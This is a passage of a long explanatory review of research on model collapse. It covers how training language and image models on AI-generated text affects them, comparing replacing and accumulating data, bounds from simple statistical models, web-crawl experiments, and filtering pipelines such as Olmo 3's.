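| The data lose their shape | Variance shrinks toward zero |
| | Whole categories of data vanish or blend together |
| | The tail disappears |
| | Models produce things that do not occur in real data |
| More data helps less | The relationship between the amount of data and test loss changes |

Many papers don't define the term explicitly, and those that speak of a catastrophic rise often don't say how large it has to be. Papers also slide from one meaning to another. Shumailov and colleagues define early collapse by the loss of the tail, but their main theorem about bell curves concerns the average distance between the original curve and the later ones. The squared distance is the sum of two terms:

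distance² = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

The narrowing of the curve affects only the second term, which can never grow very large on average. The distance grows without limit because the mean wanders off. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, a reader could easily take the theorem as proof that vanishing tails cause unlimited damage, when the tails have little to do with it. (Their own formula has the second term going to zero. It actually levels off at twice the original variance, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

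They raise a similar objection to the OPT-125M experiment. On their reading of the 2023 charts, perplexity rose at first, then fell back and leveled off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. It didn't grow without limit, so the model did not collapse by that definition. They also see no collapse by the definitions based on lost tails or blended categories, only by the one based on output that doesn't occur in real data. Their conclusion about the tail seems too lenient, because average perplexity is a poor measure of rare cases, and a shift toward highly probable text is what one would expect if models were losing the tail.

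Two teams have read the same chart in opposite ways. Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) repeatedly trained a generator of face images on a mixture that included its own output. Its error score doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. They called this collapse because the images were worse than those of a model trained on real photographs. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) cited the chart as evidence that collapse had not happened, because the score had stopped rising. Schaeffer also coauthored the Gerstgrasser paper, so the survey comes from one side of the dispute, but the two readings do follow from the two definitions.

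Researchers haven't agreed on a definition of model collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes the disagreement and defines a model as collapsed if its error is significantly larger than it would be after training on the same amount of natural data. Under this definition, a model can collapse in a single generation, whereas Shumailov and colleagues describe a process that builds up over several.

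### The assumption that earlier data disappear

The most important objection is that each model learns only from its predecessor's output, both in the proofs and in the OPT-125M runs without original data. Schaeffer and colleagues find the same assumption in most of the early papers that raised the alarm. They call it highly unrealistic, because "the entire internet is not deleted" after a developer trains a model. Old human text remains available and people keep writing more, so developers can train on both along with the AI output. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026), Turgeman and Tirer also regard this accumulation of data as more realistic, and cite work showing that it keeps the damage within bounds.

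Press coverage often left the assumption out. Schaeffer and colleagues quote a 2023 *Scientific American* article's claim that AI text, "even in small quantities, eventually becomes poisonous" to a model that trains on it. Researchers have generally been more careful. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), Xie and Hu repeat the three sources of error and call collapse inevitable, but only for models that train exclusively on synthetic data.

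Schaeffer and colleagues add that even under the unrealistic assumption, complete collapse would take a very long time. In the word-copying model, the expected number of generations until only one word is left grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. They estimate that public human text amounts to about a quadrillion tokens, and that with a dataset this large, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. This is a good answer to fears that AI models will soon produce only gibberish, but a weaker one to concern about the tail, because the rarest items can disappear in the first generation.

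They make the same distinction in their own forecast. They expect models that train on human and AI text together to lose some of the tail, which could particularly harm minority groups, but they do not expect test loss to rise catastrophically. They consider it unclear how much of the tail later models will lose, and how quickly.

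## Does keeping human data prevent collapse?

Keeping the original human data usually stops a model's errors from growing without limit, even if more AI text keeps being added. But errors may still rise before they level off, and rare features may still disappear.

### Replace and accumulate

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) changed the debate in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* by comparing two set-ups. In the replace set-up, each model trains only on its predecessor's output. In the accumulate set-up, each model trains on the original data plus the output of every earlier model. They point out that real training sets grow. Meta's, for example, grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3, presumably with more of both human and AI text.

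Shumailov and colleagues had fine-tuned an existing model, but this team pretrained every model from scratch. The original data were TinyStories, 470 million tokens of short stories at a kindergarten reading level. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those stories, so even the "real" data here were AI text, and the experiment measures how far models drift from their starting point. Each model then generated a new set of stories as large as the original. The test losses were:

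| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulate | Generation 4, replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

Under replacement, the smallest model's loss reached 2.91 by the tenth generation, and its perplexity rose from 6 to 18. One of its stories began, "When she finished eating it, she tasted it all up." At a low temperature, which makes a model favor its most probable tokens, the loss reached 9.85, a perplexity of about 19,000. With accumulation, the same low temperature had done no visible harm by the fourth generation.

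The falling losses under accumulation don't show that generated stories are as good as the originals, because a fourth-generation model trained on four times as much text as the first, which had made only one pass through the stories. In a side experiment with a fifth of the stories, one pass gave a loss of 2.56, and accumulating generated stories lowered it to 2.28 by the fourth generation. Three passes through the original fifth alone gave 1.99. Repeating the originals lowered the loss more than adding generated stories did, and took less training.

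The accumulated pool's larger size doesn't explain why accumulation avoided the damage, either. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also grew the replacement dataset as fast as the accumulated pool, but filled it only with the latest model's output. The smallest model's loss still rose from 1.82 to 2.18.

They found a similar contrast in two other kinds of model:

- **Molecules.** A model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules trained on 40,000 examples. Under replacement, its loss jumped in the first generation trained on synthetic data and then changed little. Under accumulation, it stayed roughly constant over eight generations.
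- **Faces.** An image model trained on photographs of celebrities. Under replacement, it ended up drawing essentially one face. Under accumulation, its error still crept up, though much more slowly.

The face model trained on accumulated data kept the main kinds of variation, such as gender, but seemed to stop drawing details such as glasses. It could still reproduce glasses from a photograph that contained them, so it had kept the ability but hardly ever used it. This loss of the tail happened even though all the original photographs were still in the training set.

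*Collapse or Thrive* confirmed the damage from replacing data in three more settings, including language model fine-tuning. The evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse is less consistent. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite an image study by Martínez and colleagues (2023) in which quality fell quickly even though data accumulated. That collapse seems to have occurred only when each generation added twice as much generated data as the pool already held.

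### Why the error stops growing

Linear regression, which estimates how an output depends on several inputs, shows why the two set-ups differ. The original data are *T* examples, each with *d* input numbers and one output. Each output is a true linear function of the inputs plus random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates this function, then generates new outputs for the same inputs, with fresh noise added. The next model learns from those new outputs. The error is the average squared difference between a model's predictions and the true function's values.

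For a single fit to the original data, the expected error is:

c = σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1)

Under replacement, each model starts from its predecessor's estimate and adds an independent error of its own. Independent squared errors add up on average, so after *n* generations the expected error is:

replace: c × n

Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) had already proved this formula. Gerstgrasser and colleagues worked out the case of accumulation:

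1. The *n*th model fits *n* batches of equal size. Because the inputs are the same in every batch, its estimate is the average of the estimates that each batch would give alone.
2. The first *n* − 1 batches average out to the previous model's estimate.
3. The newest batch gives the previous model's estimate plus a new error.
4. The average of all *n* batches is therefore the previous estimate plus only 1/*n* of the new error.

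Squaring turns the 1/*n* into 1/*n*², so the expected error is:

accumulate: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which is always below c × π²/6

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, however many generations follow. Suppose σ² is 1, *d* is 100 and *T* is 1,101. A single fit then has an expected error of 100 ÷ 1,000, or 0.1. After 20 generations, the error is 2.0 under replacement and 0.16 under accumulation, where it always stays below 0.17.

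The growing replacement dataset falls between the two. If the *n*th model trains on *n* times the original amount of data, all from its immediate predecessor, it adds an error of *c*/*n*. The total error after *n* generations is *c* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*), which grows roughly with the logarithm of *n*. In the example, the total is 0.36 after 20 generations and 0.75 after 1,000. It has no upper limit, but it takes many generations to become large.

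A developer with no human data left could in principle limit the error by generating more synthetic data in each generation. Xu, He and Cheng (2025) show in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* that, for a broad class of simple models, the dataset has to grow faster than in proportion to the number of generations. Doubling it each generation limits the squared error of an estimated mean to twice its initial value, but after 20 doublings the dataset would be about a million times its original size. If the estimates are also substantially biased, the dataset has to grow even faster.

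Most of these results concern averages over many runs, which can differ greatly from what happens in a typical run. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) partly addresses this by proving that, for regression and bell curves, collapse occurs with probability 1 unless the data grow fast enough or earlier data are kept.

### What the bound leaves out

Generated data can do substantial harm even when the error stays below a limit. In the regression example, the error under accumulation approaches 0.1645, which a single model would match if fitted to only 709 of the 1,101 original examples. The generated data therefore do as much harm as discarding more than a third of the human data.

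The missed improvement is larger. If people had supplied the 19 batches that models added over 20 generations, the error would have fallen to 0.005 instead of rising to 0.16. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) explains that the models' batches couldn't produce this improvement because all the generated examples derive from one batch of human data and can't contain more information than that batch did.

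Regression is also an easy case. The models only relabel real inputs, whereas a language model writes whole documents. The fitted relationship has the correct form from the start, so noise is the only source of error.

### When accumulation fails

In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) study models that generate entire examples. The models learn by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the training data most probable, which is also the aim of minimizing a language model's training loss. Barzilai and Shamir prove that accumulation keeps every generation close to the truth even as the human share of the pool shrinks toward zero. The number of examples per generation needs to grow only as a power of the logarithm of the number of generations.

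The proof needs three main assumptions:

- All the models the parameters can describe allow the same set of possible outputs.
- Near the true parameters, a small change in the parameters changes the probabilities only slightly.
- The data carry information about every parameter.

Barzilai and Shamir think that neural networks mostly satisfy these conditions, at least approximately. The last condition is doubtful for large networks because they have many redundant parameters. Turgeman and Tirer separately object that, with a fixed number of examples per generation, the guarantee covers only a limited number of generations.

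Without such assumptions, keeping the original data may not help. Barzilai and Shamir construct a case in which the first model is excellent but the second can be very inaccurate. The real data are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model can also put some probability between 2 and 3, including on an extremely narrow spike. The first model puts a tiny probability in that range because its largest training example falls slightly short of 1. With large samples, at least one of its generated examples lands between 2 and 3 in about one run in five.

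The second model can then make that stray example extremely probable by placing the spike on it. The spike is narrow enough only if the model also moves a lot of probability away from the real data. Maximum likelihood still selects this fit, because the gain on that one example outweighs the loss on all the others.

In this construction, the shape of the model family depends on the sample size. A second construction works for any sample size, and the number of generations before collapse can grow as slowly as one likes with the amount of data. Both are artificial because they depend on tiny changes in the parameters having huge effects, and Barzilai and Shamir doubt that a counterexample could exist without this. Still, the two constructions show that keeping human data is not always enough to prevent collapse.

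### Does one human example suffice?

In May 2026, *Physical Review Letters* published a result that seems to point the other way. In King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism*, the physicist Yasser Roudi says that "adding just one data point" keeps the models from generating gibberish. The preprint *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) describes the conditions under which this holds.

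The result concerns exponential families, which are simple distributions, such as the bell curve and the Poisson distribution for counts, that are completely determined by a few averages of the data. Each generation discards all earlier data and is fitted to a very large number of examples from the current model, plus a few from outside. Maximum likelihood always leads to collapse if there are no outside examples, but the models that Jangjoo and colleagues worked through did not collapse when each generation included even one, however many generated examples were used.

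That outside example is new in every round, so a thousand rounds bring in a thousand of them. The model's estimate also keeps fluctuating around the truth instead of settling on it, and Jangjoo and colleagues derive a formula for how far. For the mean of a bell curve with a known spread, the estimate's variance is 1/(2*m*) times that of the original data, where *m* is the number of outside examples per round. This is the same variance as an average of 2*m* real examples. One outside example per round therefore makes the model about as accurate as two human examples would on their own, even if it also trains on a billion generated ones.

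A prior, an assumption about likely parameter values that is built into the fitting, can also prevent collapse, but doesn't always. With the prior tested for the Poisson distribution, the expected count still fell to zero unless outside data was added.

*Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024), however, concludes that models can degenerate even if each round of training includes a limited amount of outside data, when their sampling settings distort the probabilities they have learned. For example, a low temperature leads them to concentrate on a few outputs. Whether a little human data is enough therefore depends on how the models generate text.

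According to Scientific Frontline's *Stopping AI Model Collapse and Data Cannibalism* (2026), the physicists have some evidence of a similar effect in restricted Boltzmann machines, an early, simple kind of generative network. They have not yet tested it in larger neural networks.

### New human text mixed with AI text

A new web crawl mixes human text with AI text, and developers often can't tell the two apart. Turgeman and Tirer analyzed this situation for bell curves. In their setup, each generation adds a batch of mixed examples to the pool, and the next model treats all the examples alike.

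Their criterion is a sum over generations:

sum of (human share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of the whole pool)

If the sum grows without limit, the estimates converge to the truth. If it levels off, some error remains permanently. With batches of equal size, the second factor is about 1/*t* in generation *t*. A constant human share of 1% is then enough, because 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) grows without limit. The human share can even fall toward zero if it falls slowly enough. For example, 1/ln *t* falls slowly enough, but 1/√*t* falls too fast.

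With no new human data, the expected squared error of the mean stays between one and two times its initial value. Whether this counts as collapse depends, again, on the definition.

Converging eventually may be of little practical use. If AI writes less than half of each batch, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the size of the pool. That is the same rate as with human data alone, though from a higher level. If AI writes a larger share α, the error falls only in proportion to:

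N^(−2(1 − α))

To halve the error, a developer needs 32 times as much data at an AI share of 90% and about 10¹⁵ times as much at 99%. The error can also rise before it falls. In a simulation that started with 20 real examples and added 10 per generation from a mix of real and AI data, the error first rose by 25% at an AI share of 90% and by 62% at 99%.

By Graphite's count, about half of new English articles are mainly AI-generated, which is also the share at which this slowdown begins. The threshold may differ for language models, because the theorem concerns a bell curve and assumes that all generated examples in a batch come from the latest model. Still, the theorem suggests that the AI share of newly collected text matters even if developers keep every older document.

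Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Whenever each batch included some new real pictures, every later generation of the model was better than the first. When a large share of the training pictures were AI-generated, the improvement stopped after a while, which the theory doesn't predict. They suspect this happened because their model and training method were simple. With no new real pictures, quality never improved, but any decline was limited.

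### Giving human data more weight

If developers can recognize human data, they can give it more weight in training. He et al. consider a developer who has to delete old data, perhaps under a privacy law. Each model trains on a new batch of human data plus output from the previous model. When the two datasets are the same size, the best weight for the human data is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio.

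If estimating the mean of a bell curve from the new human batch alone gives a squared error of 1, adding an equal amount of AI output and weighting every example equally reduces the error to 0.67. The best weighting reduces it to 0.62. AI output helps here because the previous model retains some information from the deleted human data. Weighting matters far more when AI output dominates. With 99 generated examples for each human one, weighting every example equally gives an error of 0.50. Raising the total weight of the human data from 1% to about 10% cuts the error to 0.10.

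This requires knowing which examples people wrote. He and colleagues point to watermarks and detectors, but detectors often miss text from the newest models. Two other methods do without this knowledge:

- **Ignoring easy tokens.** *ForTIFAI* (2025) changes the training loss so that tokens the model already predicts with high confidence no longer count. The model then stops reinforcing its most predictable patterns. In the experiments, models stayed faithful to the original data more than 2.3 times as long before collapsing. The study later appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, according to Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, who notes that the method delays collapse without abolishing it.
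- **Choosing surprising documents.** Gezici and Giannotti (2026), in *Learning by Surprise*, fine-tune on the documents that a model finds hardest to predict. Their models performed about as well as models trained on human data, and sometimes better.

### From simple models to language models

These theorems explain why accumulation helps, but they don't give a figure for how much a leading language model would lose. Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes. The direct evidence on language models is encouraging but limited. The largest model in the TinyStories experiment had 126 million parameters, the reported losses under accumulation stop at the fourth generation, and simple children's stories contain little of the rare material found in a web corpus. Test loss could also stay level while rare facts disappeared, much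 as the glasses did from the generated faces.

Most of these studies also follow a single line of models, each trained on the output of its predecessors, whereas the web contains output from many lines. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* analyzes networks of models that learn from one another. In its analysis, a model collapses if data from an unstable source can reach it, directly or through other models, but a model trained only on synthetic data can remain stable if its source is stable. A developer that is careful with its data may therefore still see its model collapse if it also trains on the output of less careful developers' models.

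The proofs also simplify by assuming that the truth stays fixed. Keeping human text from before 2022 helps later models retain the language and knowledge of that time, but it can't correct their errors about anything newer.

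## How much harm does AI text do at realistic shares?

Most experiments that train a single model on a mixture of human and AI text have found little or no harm to its average performance at the AI shares now seen on the web. But these experiments are much smaller than commercial training runs, and a model can lose rare facts and unusual styles without its average performance falling. There is also a theoretical argument that even a tiny share of AI text limits how good a model can become.

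### Why a tiny share could stop progress

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) also analyzes linear regression, but with one model that trains once on a mixture of real and synthetic examples. Both have the same kind of inputs, but a different linear function links the synthetic inputs to their outputs. Nothing in the data marks which examples are synthetic, and the model is tested only against the real function.

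The expected test error has three parts:

test error = B + V + ζ

B is the bias, the error a model makes because its fitting method favors simple answers. V is the variance, the error that comes from having a limited number of noisy examples. Both occur with real data alone, and both shrink as the dataset grows. The extra term ζ (zeta) comes from the mismatch between the two functions. With a very large dataset and inputs on a standard scale, it approaches:

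ζ = *p*² × *c*²

Here *p* is the synthetic share of the data, and *c*² is the average squared difference between the two functions' outputs. The better the synthetic data, the smaller *c*² is.

The formula holds because, with enough data, the noise averages out and the regression's best single fit to the conflicting examples is a weighted average of the two functions. If 10% of the examples are synthetic, the model ends up 10% of the way from the true function to the wrong one, and its squared error is 1% of *c*². More data from the same mixture will make the estimate of this average more precise but won't bring it closer to the true function.

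*Strong Model Collapse* states in its abstract that a synthetic share "as little as 1 per 1000" can cause collapse. The 2024 preprint gave 1%. Both figures are examples, because in the paper's theory any fixed share above zero causes collapse. "Collapse" here means that adding data eventually stops improving the model, which can happen even when the model is already very accurate.

At a share of 0.1%, the permanent error is a millionth of *c*². Suppose there are 100 inputs, and the noise variance and *c*² are both 1. The ordinary error from limited data is then about 100 divided by the number of examples, so it takes 100 million examples to fall to a millionth. At a share of 25%, the permanent error is 0.0625, and the ordinary error falls to that level after 1,600 examples. If the synthetic data were better, with a *c*² of 0.01, the permanent error would be 0.000625, and the ordinary error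 would take 160,000 examples to fall that far. The theorem is therefore a stronger reason to worry about one AI page in four, if those pages are poor, than about one in a thousand, where it gives little reason to worry.

Giving the real examples more weight reduces the permanent error but doesn't remove it unless the weight of the synthetic examples falls toward zero. Larger models may not help. Dohmatob and colleagues find that poor synthetic data generally harm larger models more, up to the size at which a model can fit every training example exactly. Beyond that size, larger models may resist the damage better, though not completely. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 37 tokens per parameter, so it is probably well below that size, although the finding comes from regression, which is only loosely comparable to a language model.

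### What the theorem assumes

The error is permanent only if the gap between real and synthetic data never closes. Dohmatob and colleagues count any data that differ from the test data as synthetic, so human pages with outdated facts would also cause "collapse". Web corpora have always contained such pages, and models have kept improving with more data. The gap may also shrink if the models that write web text get better.

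The theorem also assumes that real and synthetic examples have the same inputs, which forces the model to compromise between them. For a language model, the earlier text often indicates what kind of page it is continuing, so it can learn to continue a bland product page blandly and a personal letter differently. It has to compromise only where human and AI pages start out alike and then diverge.

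Dohmatob and colleagues also tested GPT-2 models on BabiStories, which the model Mixtral wrote in imitation of TinyStories. Both sets of stories are AI-written and much more uniform than web text. Neither the theorem nor this test can establish how much a model trained on web text would be harmed if a quarter of that text were AI-written.

### Models trained on real crawls

The most direct way to measure the harm is to compare models trained on older and newer web crawls. Hugging Face did this in 2024 while building FineWeb, an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens drawn from 96 Common Crawl releases. For each release, its researchers trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters, each on a different random sample of 27 billion tokens, and averaged their benchmark scores. The 192 models took more than 60,000 hours of computing on H100 chips.

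Some crawls produced much better models than others, and the researchers could not explain why. Models trained on the last few crawls did well. To see whether AI text might be part of the reason, the researchers counted seven words and phrases that ChatGPT often uses, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". Their frequency was roughly constant until the crawl of spring 2023 and then rose steeply. The researchers concluded that the growth in AI text did not seem to do drastic harm and might even have helped, but they warned that this might not hold for much larger training runs.

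The comparison rules out a large effect at the AI shares of the time. It can't rule out a small one, because crawls differ in many other ways and the training text had already been filtered. The AI share was also low. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues found imply that AI text was on fewer than one in ten pages in about April 2024, the date of the newest crawl.

Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for newer crawls, where AI text is several times as common. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that FineWeb now covers crawls up to June 2025, so the data exist. This is probably the most useful missing experiment on the subject, and it would take little compute, about 600 chip-hours per crawl at 2024's rate.

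### Controlled mixtures

Researchers can also mix in AI text themselves, which avoids the other differences between crawls. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They mixed unfiltered Common Crawl text with AI text in shares from 0.5% to 100%, and measured test loss on Wikipedia articles and 14 other kinds of English text.

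The effect depended on how the AI text was made. Web pages that an AI model had rephrased did no harm at any share in most tests, and they sped up training when mixed with ordinary web text. Models trained only on textbook-style chapters, which an AI model had written from keywords, did notably worse. At 1 billion parameters, a model trained on a mixture with one-third textbook text overtook one trained on plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a model trained on a mixture with two-thirds stayed behind.

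AI text on the web includes both kinds. A page that a person drafted and a model polished resembles the rephrased text, and an article that a model wrote from a search term resembles the textbook chapters. The chapters are probably the better guide to low-value AI output, but they make it look better than it is, because the researchers' prompts asked for accuracy, clear explanations and examples.

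Kang and colleagues also fitted curves to estimate the loss that each mixture would approach with unlimited data and model size. The curves projected a lower loss for every mixture than for web text alone. If AI text imposed a permanent error, the mixtures' loss should have been higher. This is evidence against applying the theorem directly to language models, though the projection goes far beyond the data and model sizes they tested. The comparison also favors AI text, because unfiltered Common Crawl contains so much rubbish that almost any coherent prose might improve it.

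Text from a more capable model was not always better to learn from. Pages that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 rephrased into clear prose were more useful for training than pages that the 70-billion-parameter version rephrased. Web text may therefore not become better training material just because newer models write it. *SynthSentry* (2026), a study of how to detect AI text in training data, also tried to show that such text lowers a model's accuracy, but found no loss.

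### Can a large model cope with junk?

Even very poor AI output might be harmless if large models can learn from almost any text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether developers need to remove low-quality text. They trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of Common Crawl, repeating the same text many times. They looked for the lowest loss that each dataset could produce, regardless of compute.

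Their main comparison used a sample of about 670 million tokens and five filtered versions of it. The filters ranged from a simple check for common English words, which kept 50.4% of the text, to the full procedure used to build DCLM-Baseline, a well-known open corpus, which kept 2.1%. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results when training used little computation, but it beat all five filtered versions when models had at least 330 million parameters and made enough passes through the data. With the smallest model, which had 15 million parameters, the unfiltered sample showed no sign of overtaking four of the five filtered versions.

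A filter improves the average page but leaves fewer pages to learn from. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which training a large model soon uses up. The result therefore applies when good text is scarce relative to computing power, and may not apply to a developer who can collect more good text elsewhere.

Mohri and colleagues then added junk on purpose:

- **Random strings.** They invented 10,000 meaningless "words" and strung them together at random. Small models got worse, but the gap narrowed as models grew, and adding 20% of this junk even helped slightly.
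- **Shuffled pages.** They took web pages from outside the sample and scrambled the order of the words. At 330 million parameters, models trained with this junk eventually did better than models without it. The exception was the most extreme mixture, with eight times as much junk as normal text, which was still improving when training stopped.

The shuffled pages could help because they contained new information. A scrambled version of "The capital of France is Paris" still puts "France" near "Paris", so the experiment doesn't show that scrambling itself helps. Real web pages can be nearly as incoherent. A program called Nepenthes traps unwanted crawlers in a maze of generated nonsense, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* found one of its pages in FineWeb. One sentence on that page begins with a match between the Red Sox and the Dutch and ends "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas."

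Unfiltered text takes far more computation to outperform filtered text when the corpus is larger. The comparison was with RefinedWeb, a filter that keeps 13% of the text. In a model with 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text outperformed it after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, about three passes through 2 billion, and about ten through 10 billion. In a model with 80 million parameters, unfiltered text outperformed it on the smallest sample but never on the largest.

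Mohri and colleagues used such crossing points to project how much compute it would take for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text on their whole pool of 240 trillion tokens. They fitted two curves, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four passes through the data. Both gave about 10³⁰ FLOP (arithmetic operations), which is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest existing pretraining runs and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030.

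In these estimates, computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. At 600 tokens per parameter, 10³⁰ FLOP would mean training a model with about 17 trillion parameters on the pool about 40 times over. With four passes, the model would need about 170 trillion parameters. The projection also extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times as large. The projection is a reasonable argument that filtering matters less as computing power grows, but it gives today's developers no reason to stop filtering.

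### Fluent text with false content

Random strings and scrambled pages are easy to recognize, so a large enough model can learn to treat them separately from normal text. Mohri and colleagues prove, in a simple mathematical setting where good and bad data have clearly different inputs, that a large model can learn both without interference, while a small one loses some accuracy. Dohmatob and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion mainly because they assume the model can't tell good data from bad.

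In one experiment, Mohri and colleagues measured loss on only the first token of each document, where no earlier text shows whether the page is scrambled. On that token, the model trained with shuffled pages lost its advantage. The harm was minor because it disappeared after a few tokens, once the model could distinguish scrambled pages from normal ones.

A fluent page with false content has no such clues. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained on enough pages saying "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would learn the wrong capital, but they did not test this. Instead, they looked for false pages in Common Crawl. They took questions from four subjects in the MMLU exam, found pages with matching keywords, and asked the model GPT-5 mini whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported it and 0.14 contradicted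 it. In all four subjects, supporting pages were at least twelve times as common as contradicting ones.

The pool dates from before 2023, so it contains very little AI text. Mohri and colleagues expect the AI share to rise and think it is unclear whether this will do harm. Their experiments are strong evidence that large models can tolerate meaningless text, but the main risk from AI text is that it is readable and sometimes wrong.

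Common facts, such as the capital of France, are probably safe because correct statements of them vastly outnumber false ones. Rare facts are more at risk. If three human pages give the right year for the building of a village church and ten AI pages repeat a wrong one, a model that can't distinguish reliable pages from unreliable ones would learn to give the wrong year about 77% of the time. The risk depends much more on the AI share of the few pages about that subject than on the AI share of the whole corpus, and AI text is most common on the obscure sites where such pages are likely to be.

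### What an average can hide

Such an error would barely change test loss. Suppose the tokens stating a particular fact make up one in a million tokens of the test text, and a model forgets the fact, so its loss on those tokens rises from 1 to 10. Its average loss would rise by 0.000009. When Kang and colleagues used their fitted curves to predict the loss of larger training runs, the predictions were off by about 0.4%, or 0.008 for a loss of 2. A model would have to forget almost 900 such facts to raise its average loss by that much.

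Benchmark averages can also hide losses on individual tests. In *Nemotron-CC* (2024), researchers added AI-rephrased versions of low-quality web pages to a training corpus. The average score on ten benchmarks rose from 52.5 to 54.0, but the score on MMLU, which tests knowledge across many subjects, fell from 48.2 to 47.1. The researchers suspect that the rephrasing may have introduced false information. A drop this small could also be chance, and when they instead mixed synthetic data with high-quality pages, the MMLU score rose slightly.

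Vocabulary may also shrink. Kang and colleagues found a slightly narrower range of words in their AI text than in Common Crawl. Words that were common in the test text but rare in the training text caused high losses, yet the corpus with the widest vocabulary did not produce the best models. On average, coherent prose seems to have made up for the missing words, but that doesn't help a user who needs one of them.

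The clearest evidence of lost variety comes from repeated training. In *SIGMA*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model for 50 rounds on a mixture of real and generated text about software and technology. After each round, the model answered the same set of prompts, and another program converted each answer into 384 numbers representing its meaning. The researchers then measured how widely the answers were spread in this 384-dimensional space.

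They did this in two ways. In one series, each round started again from the original model and trained it on text generated by the latest one. The measure of spread, which is on a logarithmic scale, fell by 151. In the other series, each round continued training the previous model, and the measure fell by 1,537. Divided over 384 dimensions, these drops mean that the squared spread in a typical direction shrank by about a third in the first series and about 98% in the second.

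Pretraining each new model from scratch, as some developers do, is closer to the first series, and even that series probably overstates the effect of AI text. The fitted trend was a fall of about 0.9 per round, or 47 over 50 rounds, so most of the fall of 151 must have come early. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of technical texts could by itself cause some of that early fall. A second, more conservative measure of spread also fell in the first series but hardly changed in the second, where the collapse was supposedly much worse. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was concentrating on a few forceful templates, but it means the size of the loss depends heavily on the measure.

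*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-2 and the larger model Qwen3-8B trained first on real clinical notes and then, for several generations, only on generated ones. Rare conditions disappeared from the notes. The models also became more confident about text they had generated, while their ability to model real medical language deteriorated 44-fold. A doctor would have trouble noticing the omissions, because a confident note that leaves out a rare disease can look normal.

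Those later generations trained on no human notes, so the experiment gives an upper limit on the damage, not an estimate for a hospital where AI writes a quarter of the records. *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (2025) also describes models that stay fluent while getting facts wrong, but again under repeated training on synthetic text. *Collapse or Thrive* found that test loss worsened slowly in milder conditions, where human and AI text accumulate and each generation trains on a sample of fixed size. Researchers have not yet measured how many rare facts a model loses when it trains once on a large web corpus with a realistic share of AI text.

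## Can developers filter low-value AI text out of training data?

Developers discard most of what they crawl, but their usual filters assess a page's form and style, and fluent AI text does well on both. Some tools look for AI text directly, but each misses a good deal of it, and few developers report using them.

### From raw crawl to corpus

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe one pipeline in unusual detail in *Olmo 3*, their report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They started with 104 Common Crawl releases, from 2013 to the end of 2024, and about one page in 80 ended up in the training data.

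| Stage | Pages left |
|---|---|
| Raw crawl | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based and language filters | 38.7 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| After quality scoring and mixing | 3.15 billion |

The rule-based filters cut the most and cost only about $11,300 to run. Length rules alone removed 103 billion pages. Other rules drop pages with too many symbols, too much repetition or too few sentences, and delete stock phrases such as "items in cart", while another filter keeps only English. These rules catch broken or repetitive AI pages but few ordinary AI articles, which have complete sentences, normal punctuation and a reasonable length.

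Exact copies made up two-thirds of the remaining pages, partly because Common Crawl repeatedly visits the same sites. If a spammer posts one AI article on fifty sites, removing exact copies leaves only one.

To find near-copies, the pipeline breaks each page into overlapping sequences of five tokens and looks for pairs of pages that share about 80% of their sequences. Replacing one token changes all five sequences that contain it, so the pipeline can miss a near-copy if about one token in 45 is different and the changes are spread out. This step should catch a template in which only the name of a town changes, but it won't catch two articles that a model wrote separately from the same prompt, because they share few exact sequences. Most of the 290,000 posts that He and Govindan found on 18 related sites would pass this step if a model wrote each one separately.

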